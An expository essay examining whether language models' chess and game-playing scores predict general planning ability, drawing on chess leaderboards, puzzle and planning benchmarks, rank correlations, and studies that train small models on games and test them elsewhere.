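In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model built to continue a piece of text. Users discovered that it played decent chess when given the written record of a game and left to continue it with the next move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that it had a rating of 1755 against other programs on the chess site Lichess. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest chat model at the time, was better at nearly everything else, but the researcher Nicholas Carlini found that it struggled to finish a game without making an illegal move.

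The gap remained in November 2026, when a public leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rated the text-completion model at 1643 and GPT-4 at 6. A program that picks legal moves at random was rated at 400, so GPT-4 played worse than random. About 13% of GPT-4's first attempts at a move were illegal, compared with 0.4% for the text-completion model. Game records are common on the web, and the text-completion model probably continued a game as it would any other text. Training for conversation may weaken that tendency.

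Language models are the first systems that both play games and do general work, so they can be used to test for correlation across systems, the claim that systems better at a game also tend to be better at other tasks. A chess engine has no score on other tasks to compare with its chess score.

### Chess and poker results

Until recently, most language models were very weak chess players. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 of them in 30 games each against an opponent that moves at random. Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average. The other models won 0.7%, and 72% of their games ended because the model kept giving invalid commands or moves. The strongest model tested against a chess engine, OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, reached a rating of 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com user.

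Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ChessArena*, tested 13 models in more than 800 games and found none that could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs. Play was similarly weak on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched in 2025 for matches between AI models. The Spectator called the play at the platform's first chess exhibition "woeful", although most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's chess rankings, well ahead of Google's previous generation.

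The best models have since passed Maia-1100, which has a rating of 1628 on chessbenchllm. These are some of the leaderboard's November 2026 figures, with each model at its best-rated reasoning setting:

| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
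| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 523 | 414 to 631 | 47 |

The top rating corresponds to roughly 2130 on the FIDE scale, the level of a strong club player. The person who runs the site expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding weaknesses. After three years of progress, only a few models have surpassed GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which costs less than four cents a game.

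Game Arena has also added Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and two-player no-limit hold'em, the game Libratus won at in 2017. The models play one another in its poker tournament, so the ranking shows which model wins most within the group, but not how much an expert could win from that model. Alberta's 2009 poker program did better in matches than its predecessor but was easier to exploit, and a ranking of language models could hide the same problem.

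### How much of the score is chess?

Different tests give conflicting results for the same models, and their small samples don't fully explain the differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 1,655 points on chessbenchllm, but by 30 points (1149 to 1119) on another leaderboard, *ChessBench* (2026). The two scales have different starting points, but the gap between two players should be roughly the same on both.

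Part of the explanation is how a test presents the game. In the standard version of Kolasani and colleagues' test, each model had to request the board and the list of legal moves before moving. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73% against the random player, counting a draw as half a win. When the prompt supplied both the board and the list, the model scored 97%. The chess was no easier, but the model had fewer commands to get right. *ChessBench* reports a larger effect from listing the legal moves, which raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%.

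Testing models on single positions avoids some of this trouble. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions that appear nowhere else. To make them, a program played six random moves for each side and then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searched for positions where one move was clearly best and the weaker version had missed it. The program discarded positions where that move was an obvious capture. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles.

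Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%. A player rated 2265 solved 50%, and the other two solved 47% and 40%. With only 20 puzzles, a few lucky guesses can put a weaker player ahead of a stronger one. The players' puzzles were also slightly harder than the full set of 100, since the models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them.

In October 2026 Epoch AI revised the test after an outside audit found that several versions of Claude often reached their text limit before submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. The new version prompts a model that reaches the limit to answer immediately. Epoch AI reran every model it could, and the scores were broadly similar. Comparisons between chess and other abilities that used the old scores would have treated some unfinished answers as bad chess.

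### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

People have written about chess for centuries, so a language model may remember a good move without working it out. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) separated remembering from working out with 1,500 positions. A third were openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces placed on the board at random.

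They measured the quality of a move in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn, by comparing Stockfish's evaluation before and after it. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at their lowest reasoning settings and GPT-5 at a moderate one. The chess engine Leela had two seconds per position:

| Positions | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss, GPT-5 | Average loss, Leela |
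|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common openings | 0.2% | 2.2% | 12 | 4 |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% | 72 | 18 |
| Randomly placed pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% | 299 | 54 |

GPT-5 loses the equivalent of about a tenth of a pawn per move in a familiar opening and about a bishop per move on a scattered board, even though it writes five times as much reasoning for the scattered boards. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies what the model remembers. That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because reasoning cut GPT-5's losses by 65% even on the scattered boards. Leela's losses also grow about fourteenfold from the first row to the last, so some of the decline must come from positions where a mistake does more damage.

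The illegal moves are better evidence, because a bishop moves the same way in every position. Leela made no illegal moves. Some of Claude's failures were notation errors, which affected 14% of its answers, but Gemini's failure rate rose just as steeply with almost no such errors. At least when they did little reasoning, these models knew the rules of chess less completely than their opening play suggests. A planner that can't reliably predict the results of its actions has the same weakness whenever a problem differs from the written examples it learned from. The weakness may be smaller in newer models with more time to think, since those at the top of the November leaderboard make a legal move on the first attempt more than 98% of the time. However, those moves come from ordinary games, where the pieces stand in familiar patterns.

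### A correlation over years and within one generation

The usual way to compare two tests is a rank correlation. It puts the models in order on each test and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests with at least five models in common. The median is 0.79 for tests of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different types. A model that does well on one test therefore usually does well on others, but this general pattern doesn't establish that chess and planning scores rise together.

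Epoch warns, however, that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures. Models released years apart fall into the same order on almost any test. Here are eight invented models, four from 2023 and four from 2026, ranked from 1 (weakest) to 8:

| Model | Year | General rank | Chess rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2023 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2023 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
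| E | 2026 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 2026 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| G | 2026 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| H | 2026 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76. Within each year's group of four models, 2023 and 2026, they add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The correlation therefore comes entirely from the three-year gap between the groups. For two models from the same year, knowing which is better at games would not help predict which is better at planning.

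OpenAI's real models show a milder version of this pattern. Sixteen of them, released from March 2023 to July 2026, have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and at least ten games on chessbenchllm at comparable reasoning settings. The index combines many tests into one number. The rank correlation between chess and the index is 0.80 across all sixteen models, but 0.30 for the five released from March 2026 onwards.

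Comparing companies weakens the link further. Claude Fable 5 led the index in the middle of 2026, with 162.48 in Epoch AI's table. But it came fourth for coherence on *ChessBench*, which multiplies the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games without an illegal move. A model with 98% legal moves and 78% clean games would score 0.764, which happens to be Fable 5's result:

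| Model | General index | Rank | Coherence | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 1 | 0.764 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 2 | 0.890 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 3 | 0.915 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.61 | 4 | 0.810 | 3 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 5 | 0.716 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.30, but it is positive only because of o3, which is about a year older than the others and comes last on both measures. Without o3, the correlation is −0.40. Four models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, and the sample excludes every model below the leaderboard's top five.

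The result is similar for a slightly larger group. Nine reasoning models from three companies, released between February and July 2026, have index scores and at least ten games on chessbenchllm. The rank correlation between their index scores and chess results is −0.47, mainly because Google's three models rank highest at chess but are among the four lowest on the index. Google may have trained its models on more chess than the other companies did. Adding one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is last on both, raises the correlation to −0.07.

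Kolasani and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.686 between chess ratings and scores on a competitive programming test among reasoning models released within a few months of each other. The p-value of 0.089 implies only seven data points, and some of these are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Thinking longer helps with both chess and programming, which may explain much of the correlation.

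Chess ratings with intervals 400 points wide are noisy, and noise shrinks measured correlations, so the true link within a generation is probably stronger than these small samples suggest. Even so, a model's chess rating is currently a better guide to when it came out and which company made it than to how it compares with its contemporaries at other work.

### Chess skill without the rest

A correlation between two abilities is useful for prediction only while systems acquire both in the usual way. Ruoss and colleagues showed how easily someone can train a system in one without the other. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with only 270 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on 10 million human games in which Stockfish had scored every legal move. That came to about 15 billion scores, which would have taken a single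 computer about 24 years to produce.

The network takes a position and a move and estimates the chance of winning. It plays without search, rating each legal move once and choosing the one with the highest estimate. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles. Only about 1% of the puzzles had appeared in its training, so it can't have memorised most of the answers and must have learned something general about chess. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, which suggests that computers exploit its mistakes more often than people do.

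This network is known for playing chess at grandmaster level, but no part of it could be used to plan anything else. Its vocabulary consists only of symbols for pieces, squares and moves, and its only output is an estimated chance of winning. Yet it shares its basic design with models that write software. A developer who wanted a high chess score from a language model could add similar training, and the score would then be weak evidence of the model's other abilities.

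Even within chess, a language model can do well on puzzles and badly in full games. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes training a small model on explanations based on an engine's analysis. The resulting model, C1-4B, reportedly solved 48.1% of the paper's chess puzzles, more than most commercial models and more than its teacher model, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8%. When other researchers had C1-4B play 32 full games against eight engines, it lost them all.

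Those researchers were Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), writing in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Their own system, Queen, separates the skills inside one program. A chess network from Leela reads the board, and a small general-purpose language model draws on the network's internal numbers to write a move and an explanation. The researchers first taught the language model to read those numbers by asking it questions, such as which pieces could give check. Then, over seven rounds, Queen analysed the positions that its best moves led to, combined the analyses into one explanation, and trained on the result, while Stockfish filtered out bad moves.

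Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, ending close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess. In the same tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. Each rating is rough because it comes from 32 games.

Before the seven rounds, Queen was rated 1782 with the engine's network and 514 without it, a difference of 1,268 points. This difference is approximate because the rating method gives 514 to a player that loses every game. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) attributes 2,183 points to the network, but it subtracts 514 from 2697, Queen's rating after the seven rounds, so its figure also includes the gain from those rounds. A version that kept the network but skipped the lessons in reading it also got 514, so Queen needed both the chess knowledge and a way to use it.

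Queen's explanations did not improve as much as its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the models out of 5 on how correctly they used chess ideas, giving Queen 2.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and itself 3.61. Sol may not be a reliable judge of its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues also report that Queen sometimes describes tactics that are not on the board. Queen plays about 600 points better than Sol but seems to be worse at explaining its moves, much as Deep Blue could not discuss the game it had won.

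### Formal plans and unfamiliar games

General indexes cover much besides planning, such as factual knowledge and mathematics, so the comparison also needs tests that require a plan. PlanBench, which a group at Arizona State University introduced in 2022, includes problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The model must write the whole plan, and a program checks it. A disguised version gives the actions misleading names, such as "feast" and "succumb", but keeps the structure identical.

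In 2024 the group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. No model without reasoning training solved more than about 5% of the disguised ones. A conventional planning program solves them all, because it doesn't use the names. As in the chess results on scattered boards, performance was good where the problem looked familiar and much worse where only its logic was the same. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found GPT-5 about level with LAMA, a well-known planning program, on standard formal problems. Disguising the names still lowered GPT-5's scores, though by less than it had for earlier models.

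PlanBench problems come with a complete list of actions and their effects, so they are closer to chess than to preparing a town for a flood. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, has no such list. It is a set of small video games without instructions, and players have to find out by trying what the controls do and what counts as winning. Pleiss and colleagues note that leading models scored below 1% when it appeared in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said that it had used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

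The software around the model affects such scores. ARC Prize has since verified a perfect score for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% in its standard setup. Both scores are far above 1%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are at opposite ends of ARC-AGI-3, but their chess ratings don't predict that gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already available in March, plays chess at least as well as GPT-6 Astra, with a rating of 2178 against 1996 on chessbenchllm and overlapping intervals. If chess ratings tracked the ability to work out an unfamiliar environment, the two models should have similar ARC-AGI-3 scores.

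### Longer tasks

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR sets each task's length by timing skilled people on it, and most of the tasks are in software. A model that completes most one-hour tasks, half of the two-hour ones and few eight-hour ones has a time horizon of two hours.

GPT-4 ranks above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on this measure, the reverse of their order at chess, where GPT-4 could not reliably finish a game. METR's 2025 estimates gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct a horizon of about half a minute and GPT-4 about five minutes, so GPT-4 could manage tasks roughly ten times as long.

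Long tasks usually need a plan, but a model's horizon can also lengthen because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a task consists of equal steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. Its horizon is ten times longer, though it may choose steps in the same way. METR's tasks, like chess games but unlike flood plans, also have a clear definition of success.

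Time horizons are also Epoch AI's own example of misleading correlations. The measurements run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), so nearly any test that the first fails and the second passes, including chess, will correlate strongly with time horizons. To find out whether chess skill helps with long tasks, researchers would have to compare models of similar age, with enough games for each to estimate its rating precisely.

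### Learning a game by playing it

Earthborne Rangers is a card game in which a player explores a wilderness, completes missions and tries not to run out of cards. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses the game because it is too obscure for models to have learned it in training. The tested part takes an experienced person two to four hours to play and has 21 objectives, which the player has to discover. A model plays ten times, keeping notes as it goes. Only the better of the last two playthroughs counts, so the model can use the first eight to experiment. Although the rules and cards are fixed, a player has to decide what is worth learning, so the test is closer to open-ended planning than chess is.

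Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that, at the test's launch in July 2026, scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. All three models scored far below an experienced player's 20 objectives, even though Gemini had a large lead over GPT-5.5 on one chess leaderboard.

The models' main tactical mistake was taking on too much fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens the day. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds out of a day, while a random player loses 3.5 cards per round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds, because they chased objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that cause fatigue. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck might allow twice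 the score of the worst and there was no penalty for experimenting. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they gained between 2 and 3.5 objectives.

These scores also depend on the setup. Once a run grows too long, software summarizes the earlier part. When Epoch AI set this to happen sooner, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 12.

To find out how people learn the game, Epoch recruited 15 players with varying experience and paid them $30 an hour, with a bonus for high scores. They played through a text interface, using the same game engine as the models, and had up to ten playthroughs. Two dropped out early. The highest human score is now all 21 objectives.

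In September GPT-6 Astra's score jumped. Leading models can now do better on average than the median person in this group, and occasionally as well as the best. But Astra's jump came partly from one card that let it bypass fatigue and the need to travel efficiently, two of the main things the test was meant to measure. The best human player had relied on the same card. Earlier models had used it too, but none had discovered how powerful it was. Epoch banned the card from the standard test and now publishes Astra's score without it. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so their older results remain roughly comparable.

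Finding the card was good planning in one sense, since a person who notices that a single purchase makes most of a project unnecessary has planned well. Epoch objects that knowing "one weird trick" is little evidence of being able to manage resources when no trick exists. Either ability can produce the same score, so readers can't tell from the leaderboard which one a model used. Epoch found out by examining how Astra played.

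The benchmark also measures learning more directly. Epoch runs a model once with ten playthroughs and once with two. In the shorter run, Epoch tells the model to score as high as it can immediately. The model's learning score is how many more objectives it reaches with ten playthroughs than with two. In July these scores were about zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 in one setting, and other leading models scored between 2 and 3.

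The comparison with people is less exact. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI compares each player's first two playthroughs with the last two. Players knew that the early ones would not count, which may have lowered their starting scores and made their learning look greater, although Epoch saw no one deliberately waste a game. The models' gains come from notes they wrote themselves, and the better models take better notes. Increasing the number of playthroughs from ten to 18 helped the models little, so they still seem to stop learning early, while a person may need dozens to master the game.

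## Training language models on games and testing them elsewhere

Researchers can test whether skill at games improves other abilities by making one model better at games and measuring what else changes. Comparing finished models can't show this kind of cause and effect. Since 2025 several groups have run this experiment with small language models, and most found higher scores on tests of mathematics and logic, though it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the games.

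These experiments examine whether the trained system itself transfers, because the model that learned the games is tested on other tasks without further training. Unlike a chess engine, a language model can do some mathematics before it has played any games, so the evidence for transfer is the rise in its score after training on them. That rise needs to be compared with the rise other training would have produced.

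### From a game's result to a changed model

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game with one bet) and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources they value differently. One model plays both sides, as in AlphaZero's self-play. On each turn it reads the rules and the position, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. A program carries out the moves and scores only the result of the game, not the reasoning, giving the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw.

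The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. The training software therefore keeps a running average b of past results for each game and each seat, and compares every new result R with it:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

Here α is a constant a little below 1, and A is called the advantage. Suppose player 1 has averaged +0.4 and α is 0.95. If player 1 wins, b rises to 0.43 and A is 0.57. If player 1 loses, b falls to 0.33 and A is −1.33. Training makes everything the player wrote, including its reasoning, more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative, in proportion to the size of A. In this example, the unexpected loss therefore changes the model more than twice as much as the expected win. When Liu and colleagues left out the separate averages, the models stopped writing any reasoning after about 200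 training steps.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion adjustable numbers that can continue a text but has had little training in answering questions. These are its average scores on six mathematics tests, a science test and a test of general knowledge:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating a larger model at Kuhn poker | 37.4% |
| Imitating a larger model at all three games | 39.7% |
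| Self-play at Kuhn poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play at all three games | 44.5% |

Kuhn poker alone accounted for 9.4 of the 10.5 points. A person can work out its whole strategy on paper, so the model can hardly have learned much about planning from it. It may have learned a habit of reasoning. To decide whether to call with a queen, a player has to work out what calling is worth if the opponent holds the jack and if the opponent holds the king, then combine the two. Liu and colleagues found examples of this kind of case analysis and expected-value calculation both in the games and in the model's later mathematics, but they looked for them only after seeing the gains.

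The gain depended on the model. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 10.1 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0. A later attempt to repeat the experiment also had a weaker result on at least one test. When Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base for *STRATAGEM*, the model's score on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition fell from 50% to 45% after training. The SPIRAL team had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same competition.

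### GameSmith's invented games

A later paper, *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three simple games. The share of drawn games rose from 7% to 25%, and the model learns little from a draw about which moves were good. Because the model soon had little left to learn from the three games, *GAMESMITH* used GPT-5 to invent more.

GPT-5 wrote the rules of each game and the code specific to it, such as which moves are legal and who has won. Fixed code handled the rewards and the hidden information. A different model then wrote its own version from the rules alone, and the software rejected the game if the two versions gave different results. This check matters because an error in the code can reward the wrong player. When the team deliberately reversed the winner in the three original games, no other test detected the change.

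Of 80 proposed games, 26 were kept. In one, a player who completes a square of a single colour loses. In another, players bet on which hand has the higher remainder when the sum of its cards is divided by a given number. Together with the three original games, these made 29 families, from which the software generated 336 variants with different rules, sizes and notation.

Training had two stages. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, played the games against itself, and the small model learned to imitate 8,208 examples of its reasoning and moves. The small model then trained by self-play. Li and colleagues tested the results on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. They also trained models on three other sets of examples from the same teacher. One set came from the three original games, another from ordinary reasoning problems, and the last from the invented games with the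 reasoning deleted:

| Model | Before training | Reasoning deleted | Ordinary problems | Three games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

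For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating a teacher's play at the invented games added 17.0 points and imitating the same teacher on ordinary problems added 15.3, so the games added only 1.7 points more. The difference was 3.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.3 for GLM-4-9B. Mistral-Nemo, which Li and colleagues describe as the weakest of the four models, scored 5.8 points lower after the games than after ordinary problems, and training on the three original games left it slightly worse than before.

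The case for training on games is reasonable despite these small margins. The ordinary problems came from eight collections with known answers, and the team kept only the teacher's correct solutions. The games needed no answers from people. Competition mathematics made up 43% of the ordinary examples and none of the game examples, yet the game-trained Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on mathematics (45.7 to 40.6).

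However, the model seems to have processed about five times as much text in the game run as in the ordinary run. The two datasets contained the same amount of text, but it was divided into 8,208 game examples and 40,042 ordinary ones, so a game example was about five times as long on average. Both runs had 2,056 steps with 32 examples each, so the model went through the game examples eight times and the ordinary ones 1.6 times. Some of the game text was rules and positions, but the extra training could by itself explain a margin of two or three points.

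Using a wider variety of games had a clearer benefit. With the number of examples fixed, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, with the largest gain between four and eight. Adding more examples from a fixed set of 29 families raised the score to 62.3 at about 1,000 examples, after which it stayed flat.

### What self-play added

Self-play added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B. Li and colleagues report each run at a selected point in its training, which can make gains this small look larger than they are. Most of the improvement came from the earlier imitation stage, and self-play, the stage that resembles AlphaZero, contributed the least.

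Even that gain required a change to the training method. With hundreds of variants, the model meets each one only a few times, so a separate running average for each variant is unreliable. Using such averages, self-play lowered two of the four models' scores. GameSmith instead mixes the latest results for a game with an estimate from similar games:

b = (K × ȳ + κ × m)/(K + κ)

K is the number of other recent plays of the same game from the same seat, ȳ is their average result, m is the estimate from similar games, and κ sets the weight given to m. Suppose the other four plays averaged +0.5, m is +0.1, and κ is 4. Then b = (2 + 0.4)/8 = 0.3, and a win has an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The full method also subtracts an estimate of how good the position was before the move. In effect, the training software uses information from one game in another so that the model can learn from both.

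### Format and practice at reasoning

The runs with the reasoning deleted show that learning to present answers properly is not enough to improve on these tests. In those runs, the models saw the same positions and the same good moves, but learned to answer at once. Qwen3-4B-Base gave its answer within the first 32 characters in 99.9% of its replies. The three larger models wrote most of their answers in the square brackets used for game moves, even when the question was not about a game.

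Format could still matter. The game examples and the ordinary ones both taught the models to reason first and then put the answer in a box, where the grading program looks for it. A base model that could work out an answer but often failed to present it would improve with either kind of example. Llama's small improvement after SPIRAL fits this account, because that model could already answer questions. But GLM-4-9B gained more than ten points under GameSmith, so format is probably only part of the explanation.

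Practice at written reasoning explains more. Imitating any careful teacher provides it, which is why the ordinary problems did nearly as well as the games. A similar pattern appears when models learn from their own attempts instead of a teacher's. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then gave all three copies, and the original, the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles:

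| Training | Score on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on mathematics gave 84% of the improvement that training on games gave. The game-trained model's lead of 1.2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0) is probably real, but a simple explanation is that Reasoning Gym includes a category of games, where that model led. It also led on algebra and graphs, while the mathematics-trained model led on geometry.

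Stratagem explicitly aims to train general reasoning. Feng and Yin's team had GPT-4 grade how abstract the reasoning in each game was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplied the advantage by that grade. A win counts for little if the model reasoned that a king beats a queen, but counts in full if it listed the cases and compared their expected values. A smaller bonus rewards reasoning that deepens and adapts during the game.

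The team counted gains in mathematics, general knowledge and programming as transfer. The score on a standard programming test rose by 10 points to 78%. The score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 10% to 20%, which is only three more correct answers out of 30. GPT-4 supplied part of the reward, so these gains are evidence for teaching a style of reasoning and weaker evidence of what a model learns from winning.

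### Learning from a program that searches

A language model's account of a game may contain no real planning, so *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) used a program that does plan as the teacher instead. The team trained networks like MuZero's on board games and had them run 50 simulations for each decision. Software then turned the record of the search into a written explanation that compared the chosen move with an alternative and, where possible, gave the opponent's likely reply. The software replayed every sequence of moves under the rules to make sure the explanation was true. In other examples, the model had to answer questions about the position itself, such as which moves were legal or what the board would look like after a given move.

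After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 45% of its matches at games it had not trained on, up from 15%. Its average on six mathematics tests, the team's measure of transfer, rose from 24.1 to 36.6. Gains on other models varied. This training comes closer than SPIRAL to teaching a language model what a planner does, and the results show that playing strength and mathematics can improve together. But the explanations also give the model practice in comparing options step by step, which could help with mathematics even if the model learned nothing about looking ahead.

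### What the model could already do

Training by trial and reward can only strengthen reasoning that the model sometimes produces. If the model can already reason in useful ways, training on games may do little more than make it do so more often. GameSmith's gains levelled off after about 1,000 examples, which suggests this may be happening, since that seems too few to teach a new ability from scratch.

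Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the internals of three small models before, during and after they learned tic-tac-toe. The trained models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions. Untrained models that had to answer in the same format chose one in 0.4% to 8%, so the trained models had learned more than the answer format.

Before training, simple decoders could already use the model's internal numbers to tell with perfect accuracy whose turn it was, how far the game had gone and whether the position was legal. They were less accurate on strategic facts, such as whether a player must block or which positions are reflections of each other, and training left that accuracy almost unchanged. Training mainly made the stage of the game more prominent inside the model. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to make better use of information already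 in the prompt.

The best model's accuracy on a three-by-three board fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time. A skill that depends this much on how the board is presented is unlikely to help much with other kinds of planning.

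The study was limited to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The decoders read the models at the end of the prompt, before the models wrote any reasoning, so they would miss a plan that a model worked out in its text. Nagar and Tan also tested only a fixed list of concepts, and the models might use others.

Training on chess seems to help a language model less when it starts with little knowledge of the game. Hwang and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), trained models on chess puzzles by trial and reward. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' performance levelled off and that their poor grasp of the rules seemed to hold them back. Supplying a list of legal moves was important for the models to learn at all. After training with infrequent rewards, one of Llama-3.1-8B's explanations was a stream of unconnected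 words.

Rewarding good moves does little to help a model that can't tell what a move does. Later chess training has aimed mainly at improving chess play. Zhang and colleagues measured performance on puzzles and full games. Liu and colleagues, who built the ChessArena tournament, trained two of its weakest models, hoping to improve their strategic reasoning.

A good strategy may also fail to carry over to a harder version of the same task. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a model to find inputs that make a short program produce a given output. It learned to work backwards from the output and reached about 90% accuracy. On unfamiliar programs whose outputs differed in length from their inputs, it often went back to guessing whole answers, and accuracy fell to 6%.

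Adding single-solution problems to the training nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on the harder tasks. This experiment involved no games, but its result fits GameSmith's finding that variety matters. It also means sound reasoning in a training game is weak evidence of sound reasoning elsewhere.

### Does better play mean more transfer?

If the models were learning to plan, those that became stronger players should also have gained more on other tests. Li and colleagues had models play best-of-three series against another small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at 54 variants that neither had trained on:

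| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Series won | Average over 13 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three games, imitation | 26.7% | 60.6 |
| Three games, imitation and self-play | 33.5% | 62.5 |
| GameSmith's games, imitation | 39.7% | 62.5 |
| GameSmith's games, imitation and self-play | 42.5% | 64.9 |

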